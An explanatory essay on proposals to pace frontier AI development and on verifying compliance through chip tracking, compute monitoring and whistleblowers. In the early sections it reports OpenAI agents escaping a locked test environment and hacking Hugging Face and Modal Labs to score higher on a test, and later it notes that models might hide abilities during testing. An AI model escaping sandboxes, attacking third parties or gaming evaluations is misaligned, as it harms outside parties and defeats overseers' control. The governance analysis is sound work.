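A cap also leaves open who may use the year's allowance. If it applies to the best model anywhere, companies have a reason to race to reach the limit first. A separate cap for each developer would force a company that starts behind to stay behind. Because a single index combines many abilities, the cap would delay a model that is better at finding drugs as much as one that is better at breaking into computers. That delay is hard to justify when the rule takes no account of whether safety has improved in the meantime.

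### The request for tools to slow down

In July 2026 people inside the companies began to ask for a more deliberate approach. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

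A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signers, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence; and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The signers asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research and development.

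The letter's signers asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This probably explains much of the letter's support, since people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree that somebody should be able to. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, according to the AI commentator Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He wrote that it made him noticeably more hopeful that humanity would survive, partly because so many insiders were willing to sign. But the signers did not specify when the tools should be used, and they could still disagree about that when the time came.

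The letter concerns automated AI research in particular. Its signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to achieving it, and that nobody can predict exactly how much it would accelerate progress. In its full form, known as recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds its own more capable successor without people taking part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. A developer that cannot fully secure or monitor one model would have to rely on that model to build the next, and any fault the developer missed could carry over.

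Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress propose setting thresholds for automated AI research, then shifting resources away from the riskiest work when developers reach them. This is narrower than a cap on all progress, because companies could keep improving and selling ordinary products while moving researchers and compute to safer projects.

The plan needs a measure of how much research AI is doing. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude "led" is one candidate, but a company might change how it rates itself as it neared a threshold. Deciding which work is riskiest would also be difficult. An experiment that shows why a model ignores instructions may also show how to make it more useful, so the same project could count as safety research or as a step towards superintelligence.

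### Amodei's three steps

When people first proposed a pause in 2023, nobody had a good answer for how developers would use the extra time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls thinking that studying the alignment of those early models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

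He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not show how he arrived at these figures.

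Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models and making technical progress, but take enough time to align and safeguard them, while outsiders confirm that they have. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

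Embedded evaluators are outside experts, for example from METR, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". An evaluator present during training might notice a skipped safety check that no test of the finished model would reveal.

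Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and OpenAI followed. The results so far are mixed. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, METR found that Anthropic's rate of capability progress had almost doubled in a year, mostly because the company was using its own AI. Governments would want to know that, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, in order to protect their intellectual property.

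Evaluators can slow AI development only if companies agree to limits, and Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is the likely obstacle, since it generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. He wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work on binding ones.

Amodei's argument about timing could be used to postpone a slowdown indefinitely. If a slowdown was pointless in 2023 because the models were too simple to learn from, a developer can always say that researchers will learn more from next year's models. The argument holds only if there is a point at which present models are informative enough and the next ones too dangerous. Amodei thinks that point has come, but a company that profits from each new model should not be the only judge.

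### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law with more definite limits and lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

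The speed limit is a waiting period. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Safety work would probably be exempt. Researchers could keep using older models, and the essay treats AI that assists human researchers differently from AI that builds its successor alone. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, notes that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction under control.

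If each generation of AI has to help build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait allows four, even if training takes no time. That would greatly slow a developer that might otherwise produce a new generation every week or two, but would hardly affect one that produces a major new model twice a year. The rule also doesn't limit how much a model can improve in one generation, so a single very large improvement could still take a developer from a manageable model to a dangerous one.

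A developer might also avoid the waiting period by making many small improvements, none of them significant enough to trigger it. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

Anthropic has adopted its own wait. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it is 14 days, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. Amodei admits that this is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and concedes that the delay is small compared with the lead American developers sometimes have over Chinese ones.

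### Thresholds that depend on safeguards

A waiting period ends on a fixed date whether or not the model is safe. For pacing AI development more broadly, Amodei therefore prefers capability thresholds. A qualified agency would decide what safety and security each level requires, and would block the training or use of models that reached a level without meeting those requirements. He suggests CAISI, the AI safety body at the US standards institute NIST, for this role. He gives no values for the thresholds.

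A few hours later, OpenAI published a similar idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a system that shares human intentions could escape control if it far exceeded human understanding. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they asked other developers to make the same commitment.

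Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does. The limit would rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. The second condition could weaken the limit considerably, because if help from AI counts as human capability, each new model could justify raising the limit for the next.

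To measure progress, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n pieces that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Perfect prediction would give 1, but no model can reach that on ordinary writing because it is partly unpredictable. Strong models can all score near the top of an exam, which makes a growth cap hard to enforce. Their perplexity on a large body of text still differs slightly, so measuring it could help with this problem.

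The measure has other faults. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, who had proposed the idea a week earlier, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common standard.

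OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Its plan relies on agreement among developers, whereas Amodei wants limits set by law. Both plans allow development to continue as long as safeguards keep up, and both could fail if developers can satisfy the tests without making their models safe. Zvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's AI law and a separate policy of its own.

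### Banning superintelligence

Whether pacing is enough depends on how quickly extra time makes AI safer. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a large difference, while Scher and colleagues say that solving the problem could take decades. Neither has shown how fast safety research will progress. Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes careful work can make the risks very small, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

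The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Work on less capable AI could continue. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including researchers and public figures.

The ban would end only when scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public supported building it. The signers do not say how large a majority of scientists counts as a consensus, or how anyone would show that a system is safe before building it. A convincing demonstration might need experiments on models closer to superintelligence than a cautious regulator would allow.

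Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he believes developers can make it safely, and he does not want to lose the benefits. Zvi replies that Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he disagrees with the signers mainly about whether such an agreement is possible. If not, he needs to defend the other two reasons on their own.

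A ban on superintelligence could mean losing very large benefits. Amodei believes AI could help to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Doctors and scientists could still use existing models under a ban, so the benefits lost depend on how much more a superintelligence could do for them, and how soon, which nobody can measure in advance.

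A ban also needs to set its limit well below superintelligence, because developers cannot be sure what a training run will produce. Scher and colleagues set the limit before AGI that could automate AI research. Their draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. People could keep using existing models, but large groups of chips would be subject to checks.

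The upper threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that much training compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Anyone can already download both models, but under the agreement no company could legally train an equally capable one in the same way. Scher and colleagues defend the low threshold by noting that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous system, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, better algorithms and data will let a training run of this size produce more capable models.

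They acknowledge that their plan gives up useful AI, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the alternative is worse. The halt would last until researchers had solved the critical problems of alignment, and the parties could change the thresholds while it was in force.

### Why a ban on large training runs may not last

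Better algorithms gradually weaken any limit stated in FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of R is

t = ln R / ln k

The draft agreement's two thresholds, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, differ by a factor of 100. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). At 6-fold a year, the drop will take about 2.6 years. Developers could then reach, without approval or monitoring, a capability that was once at the edge of the ban.

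The table applies the same formula to larger models. The figure for the largest current runs, about 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from Hot Air. Each cell gives the time for a 3-fold yearly fall, with the time for a 6-fold fall in brackets.

| Training needed today | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²² FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | already there | 4.2 years (2.6) |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.3 years (0.8) | 5.5 years (3.3) |
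| 10²⁷ FLOP (largest current runs) | 6.3 years (3.9) | 10.5 years (6.4) |

These figures assume that the rate stays constant and is the same for every capability. Some abilities may need a great deal of compute however good the algorithms become. The compute needed for others may fall faster, because developers can train a small model on the output of an existing large one.

Small groups of chips make the problem worse. The draft agreement lets people keep 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At full speed, these would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to perform 10²². After 4.2 years of 3-fold annual improvement, the same chips could do in a week what would have taken them two years at the start.

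The parties could keep lowering the thresholds instead. To hold capability steady against a 3-fold yearly improvement, they would have to cut the upper limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within 4.2 years, and to 10²⁰ within 8.4. By then the ban would cover work that a student could do on one H100 chip, which can perform 10²⁰ operations in a little over a day.

This is Scher and colleagues' strongest reason for restricting research as well as training. They would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence, including some machine-learning research, and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers would help reveal violations. A limit on training alone is unlikely to hold if a halt may have to last for decades.

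For the 100-fold gap to last ten years, the research limits would have to hold efficiency gains to no more than about 58 per cent a year. For it to last twenty, they would have to hold gains to about 26 per cent, which is roughly a fifth of the 3-fold rate on a logarithmic scale. The ban on large runs would help, since researchers could no longer test ideas at full size, but the parties would probably still have to suppress much of the remaining progress.

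That would seriously restrict science. A new algorithm can fit in a short paper or a conversation, and the same discovery may make a hospital's software cheaper and a secret training project easier. Researchers would need officials' permission to pursue an idea before anyone knew its uses. Scher and colleagues say they would target the restrictions narrowly, but a narrow list may miss the advance that matters, while a broad one could stop work unrelated to superintelligence.

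The restrictions could also hold back the safety research that is supposed to end the halt. Amodei's case for pacing helps supporters of a ban more than he intends, because if current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", researchers could learn from them for years without training anything larger. But they might still be unable to show that their methods would work on a much more capable system.

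### Compute or capability

Capability thresholds do not weaken as algorithms improve. A rule against models that can automate AI research would apply equally to one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP and one trained with 10²². It would also leave large but harmless models alone, unlike a limit on total FLOP, which does not measure what a model can do.

A developer knows the size of a training run before it starts, but often learns what the model can do only after it exists. By then a thief could copy its weights, or the company could already be using it. Tests also show only what a model does while being tested, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for self-improvement. Companies can therefore apply capability thresholds, but they may first have to build the model that crosses them.

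Regulators could use compute to decide which projects to examine and capability to decide what those projects may do. A low compute threshold would then do much less harm than it does in a ban. A Hot Air column objects that a sample bill from Anthropic defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the size of today's largest runs, while laws in California and New York use 10²⁶. The column treats the lower threshold as a burden on smaller companies, which it could be if every model above it needed expensive audits.

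A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would stay useful for longer than one of 10²⁶. If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a model with today's frontier capabilities would take less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train in about 2.1 years and less than 10²⁵ in about 4.2. A regulator could limit the burden by asking for a short declaration and a basic test at 10²⁵ FLOP, and requiring full audits only of models that did well on the test. Developers of the largest models would still need permission before training, because a test of the finished system could come too late.

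## How compliance could be checked

To enforce a limit on training runs, inspectors have to know what privately owned computers are running, including some that may be at undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides this into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers describe their declared work truthfully, and that nobody is doing undeclared work, either on spare capacity in a known data centre or on undisclosed chips.

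An inspector would start at the chip factories, look for the chips they have already sold, and then check what all those chips are being used for. Forbidden research needs separate checks because much of it requires very few chips.

### Counting new chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them, mostly in a few plants, probably two or three. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need.

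Under the draft agreement, inspectors would track each chip from the making of its processor and memory through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared data centre. They would use factory records, sales records and their own observations to learn how many chips exist and who holds them. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips so that inspectors could watch. Chipmakers would have to reveal their output, their customers and some information about new designs. These are valuable secrets, but they would not let a rival copy an AI model.

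Inspectors could count the memory separately as a cross-check. A manufacturer that under-reported its finished chips would have to explain where the rest of the memory went.

These checks are mostly bookkeeping and need no new technology. They could fail if a country built a supply chain that avoided the present bottlenecks. China is building its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips. Under the draft, a plant that did not admit inspectors would have to stop making AI chips, but the inspectors would first have to know that the plant existed.

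David Krueger, an AI researcher, would stop chip production altogether. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, he said this would be more robust than a complicated system of technical checks. Inspectors could confirm that a factory has shut more easily than they could trace everything it ships, but they would still have to find the existing chips. The world would also lose the useful work that new chips could do, which is why Scher and colleagues prefer monitoring.

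### Finding the chips already sold

Under the draft, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or on one network would have to declare them. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

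Some owners would not declare all their chips, and the chance of catching them depends on how many they have. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the transmission lines, substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 chips. They also suggest visiting other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre. These methods reveal little beyond a site's location and power use.

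A site of 1,000 H100s draws about as much power as 1,000 American homes, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find one that small. Below 100 chips, they think finding a site may become quite difficult. Inspectors would then depend on sales records, interviews with the technicians who fit out data centres, payments to owners who come forward, and police work against smugglers. This means examining the business of many firms that have done nothing wrong. To limit the exposure, the draft would let domestic authorities see all the records and foreign inspectors only a sample. But a rival government's greatest fear is that the domestic authorities are themselves hiding something.

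The draft's deadlines for consolidating clusters are inconsistent. The main text gives each country 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Inspectors would also start with incomplete records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Better checks on exports could at least stop the gap from growing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where a chip is, whether its buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone is using it for a prohibited purpose. American export officials, the exporters themselves or accredited auditors could do the checking. Avellar and Grunewald wrote with US export controls in mind, but they think the same methods could help monitor an international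 agreement.

A chip could also report its location through its firmware, the software built into the hardware. Inspectors could then learn where a company keeps its computers without seeing what it runs on them. Existing chips would need an update, which their owners could decline to install. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with security fixes that owners want, and expect it to work better against individuals and firms than against a determined government.

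### How many chips could go missing

How accurate the count has to be depends on what a hidden cluster could do before anyone found it. If N chips each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a training run of C operations takes

t = C / (N × 10¹⁵) seconds

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with low-precision 8-bit numbers. The figure of 10¹⁵ assumes that half of that capacity goes to useful work, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. It also assumes that the chips work well together and never break down.

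The table applies this formula to the draft's limit of 16 chips and to larger clusters.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time for 10²² FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 116 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 116 days |

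A thousand hidden chips could complete a forbidden run in under two weeks, possibly before a suspicious government had obtained an inspection. If inspectors need three months to find a cluster, about 130 chips are enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP before they find it. If they need a year, 32 are enough. The draft's ban therefore depends on the inspectors' ability to find clusters of roughly 100 chips, which is about the size at which Scher and colleagues expect the search to become difficult.

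A rule that covered only the largest training runs would be much easier to check. To finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, a violator would need about 130,000 chips, and a site that large is hard to hide from satellites. A strict ban with a lower limit leaves inspectors far less room for error, though its supporters may still be right that it is safer.

Suppose the world has roughly ten million H100-equivalents. A count that is 99.9 per cent accurate would still miss about 10,000. Those chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day if they were all in one building, but would be nearly harmless if they were scattered in ones and twos through university offices. Inspectors should worry less about the total number missing than about anyone gathering chips together. The draft asks governments to make "reasonable efforts" to watch for this, forbids owners to network small clusters into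 large ones, and restricts research into training a model across many distant sites.

These times would double if the chips achieved only half the assumed efficiency. Better algorithms could more than cancel out that margin.

### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they have to tell whether its work is permitted. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts as part of their research, focus on work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues' methods may therefore suit a rule on frontier models better than a ban with that limit.

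The simplest technical check is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. During training, chips must keep sharing updates to the model's weights, while a chatbot mostly sends text. If a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, and each rack of chips can send only 10 megabytes a second, sharing one full update takes about 28 hours. The same connection could carry more than two million words of text every second. An inspector only needs to see the cables and confirm that nobody has changed them, so this check exposes almost nothing about the model. But developers can train with smaller or less frequent updates, and a service that produces video needs a faster connection than one that produces text.

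Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of technical monitoring that would reveal more. Some chips already have security features that protect their data and control which software they start. Similar features could record traces of what a chip does, for confidential analysis later. These could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but a government would have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed or supplied, and owners might have to replace insecure chips.

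Network taps are separate devices that copy the data passing between chips. Inspectors would compare the copied data with the work the operator had declared. Both sides could examine the taps before installation, and the taps might work with existing chips. The copied data would be very sensitive and might include a model's weights and its users' conversations.

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. They can show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used, but they cannot reveal the content of conversations. Inspectors must know how much power each kind of work should take, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

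Inspectors could check what a declared training run did by repeating part of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method in which the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between saves. An inspector picks one interval, repeats the training, and checks that the result matches the next saved version. The survey also describes a proposed guarantee processor, housed in a tamper-proof enclosure, that would record how much compute a run used and which data went into it.

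Inspectors don't have to repeat much. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the institute where Scher and his co-authors work, proposes random samples from records that the operator has already committed to and can no longer change. If a fraction f of the records are false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

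If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, and if only 0.1 per cent are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed is almost the same whether the data centre handled a million jobs or a billion, so an honest operator would lose little computing time.

Sampling the records cannot catch work that was never recorded, so inspectors also have to show that the chips had no time for such work. Even a 10 per cent error in estimating chip use at a site with 10,000 chips could hide the work of 1,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

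*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that monitoring must meet at least one of three standards to slow training substantially. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute enough of the output that less than 0.01 per cent of it could carry hidden information. When the post was written, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

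Even the 95 per cent standard would not enforce the draft's ban. At a site with 100,000 chips, the remaining 5 per cent, or 5,000 chips, could perform 10²⁴ operations in just over two days. The standard makes more sense for slowing frontier development, where it would cut the compute available for secret training by a factor of 20.

The monitoring equipment may create a security problem. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes that the inspecting and inspected countries are the world's two most capable hackers, in which case neither will accept a device that makes its data centres easier to break into. MIRI's design would analyse the evidence on computers with no outside connection. It would use zero-knowledge proofs only if they become practical. These proofs let an operator prove a statement about its data without showing the data.

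### The problem of running finished models

Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one dangerously, for example to design its successor. In 2025 they thought existing models were not clearly capable enough for this to be a serious problem, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude now leads suggest that monitoring has already become harder.

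Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that the effect on regulation depends on where developers use the extra inference. They may use it to answer customers' questions, or internally as part of a more complex way to train models. A data centre that only generates text could still be writing practice problems and solutions to train the next model.

Some tools for checking inference are close to ready. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such tools, reports that cloud companies already have hardware that runs a model in a protected area and can confirm which software was running. They do not yet offer this confirmation through the services customers use to reach the models. Certifying each output would take more research. Three vendors sell a check that depends on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but *Beyond Training* rates it adequate only against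 less capable users, because the written reasoning may not match what the model computed.

### Chips made only for inference

Governments could avoid some of this monitoring if the chips in ordinary data centres were bad at training AI models. Models produce text one piece at a time, which needs a lot of memory but little arithmetic. In *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, Yuan and Long (2026) report that general-purpose AI chips use less than a tenth of their arithmetic capacity during this work, and that buyers who need more memory have to buy more arithmetic capacity with it. Companies may therefore want chips specialised for producing text just to save money.

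A chip with as much memory as an H100 and a tenth of its arithmetic speed could produce text about as fast as an H100, but 10,000 of them would have only the training power of 1,000 H100s. They would take 32 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 12 days for one of 10²⁴ FLOP. Even in this example, inference-only chips would do much less to enforce the draft's lower limit than to prevent frontier training.

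Inspectors could examine a sample of these chips once at the factory and would learn nothing about the models that customers later ran on them, which is a large advantage over network taps. But reading a long document takes far more arithmetic than writing a reply, so a data centre would probably keep some general-purpose chips, and these would still need monitoring. Governments would also have to collect the old chips and verify their destruction, or the new ones would only add to the world's supply. The draft might also hinder development of these chips, since it restricts research into more efficient AI chips and would need an exemption for this kind.

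Inference-only chips do not stop a model from doing research. They would make it harder to train the next model with the results.

### Why research is harder to check

Inspectors can't trace an algorithm by a serial number, or by its electricity use until someone runs it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these methods with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in around 35 hours. Under the draft agreement, anyone could own 16 such chips without monitoring, so people could do much of the forbidden research on unmonitored hardware.

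Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements only help when a model is large. Researchers need more chips to test such ideas at scale, which makes their work easier to notice. A ban could therefore slow research even if it missed most small experiments.

Few people can do this work, which makes compliance easier to check. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues estimated that leading AI companies employed about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds were critical. Scher expects that making the research a crime would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls this speculative. Most people obey the law, and investors would not fund an illegal laboratory.

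AI systems may soon do most of the research. They are easy to copy and harder to find than people, especially if they can run on a home computer. But a company can record everything its AI agents do without violating anybody's privacy.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. Inspectors could work full time inside companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, so people from another country would not need to see the rest. Inspectors would need to know that it had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way.

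Finished models and their training code can also show signs of forbidden research. Under the draft, medium-sized training runs may use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in the code is one sign. Another is a model that performs much better than its size and methods can explain. These checks reveal research only after someone has used the results, and a secret project would not submit its model for testing.

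### Informants, interviews and civil liberties

Inspectors depend largely on people to reveal secret projects. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they need no new technology, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 87 per cent in a project with 200 people and 18 per cent in one with 20. A government could lower the odds further by choosing people it trusts, so whistleblowing is least effective against the small research teams that chip counts also miss.

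Whistleblowing is less intrusive than most alternatives because informants volunteer. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft would also offer asylum to informants and their families. But someone inside a guarded military laboratory might have no safe way to leave or report, and governments could see a foreign reward as payment for treason.

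Inspectors could also interview researchers who used to work on topics the agreement now forbids, but this puts more pressure on people who may be innocent. An official from the researcher's own country could attend to prevent abuse, though that official might also frighten the researcher into silence. Better lie detection would make the answers more useful, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could misuse it. American intelligence agencies require polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening staff. Scher would treat even a weak signal as a reason to investigate further, which could subject many honest people to searches.

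Intelligence agencies do not need permission from the countries they watch, so they may be the best way to detect a secret state project. But their evidence is hard to share, because publishing it can reveal how they got it. Other countries would have to trust American or Chinese claims they could not check.

The restrictions also go well beyond spying. The draft forbids anyone to fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. It cites the American law on nuclear secrets, which can make information secret from the moment a private person thinks of it. No court has settled whether that law violates the constitutional right to free speech.

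The loss of privacy depends on how many people the authorities have to watch. Regular interviews with 5,000 specialists would resemble the vetting that governments already do for secret work. Scher and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and monitoring all of them would be mass surveillance. If better algorithms let more people do dangerous work on cheaper machines, governments would be under pressure to move from vetting specialists towards mass surveillance.

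Some of the draft's provisions would weaken its checks. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if every member of the agreement's executive council approved the inspection. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Countries could also limit physical access to their most sensitive data centres, including military ones, where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

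### What could start now

The published estimates differ greatly between methods that rely on people and those that rely on new equipment.

| Check | How soon it could work | Source of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower programmes | now | Baker and colleagues |
| Inspectors inside known laboratories | now | AI Frontiers |
| Locating large data centres | days or weeks | Scher and colleagues |
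| Checks on exported chips | about a year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| On-chip monitoring that could resist a state | two to five years of development, then one to four to install | Scher and colleagues |
| Network taps and analog sensors | no date, substantial research needed | Baker and colleagues |

The second row comes from *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. It proposes that the United States and China admit each other's inspectors to their leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and experiment logs but not change anything. They could also question staff, visit data centres and look at the jobs using the most compute to see whether AI systems were doing forbidden research. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes.

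This is probably the only plan that could check detailed rules on automated AI research within months, though it would require giving up a great deal of secrecy. The commentary replies that Chinese spies can already steal much of what American companies know, so inspections would change little. But stealing some secrets is slower and less complete than reading every message and experiment log, and inspections would also put customers' private data at risk. If the agreement later collapsed, each country would keep what its inspectors had learned.

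Inspectors would also see only the laboratories they visited. The commentary relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity data to rule out others. These might be enough to detect a site with 100,000 chips, but they are less likely to reveal a secret research group with 16.

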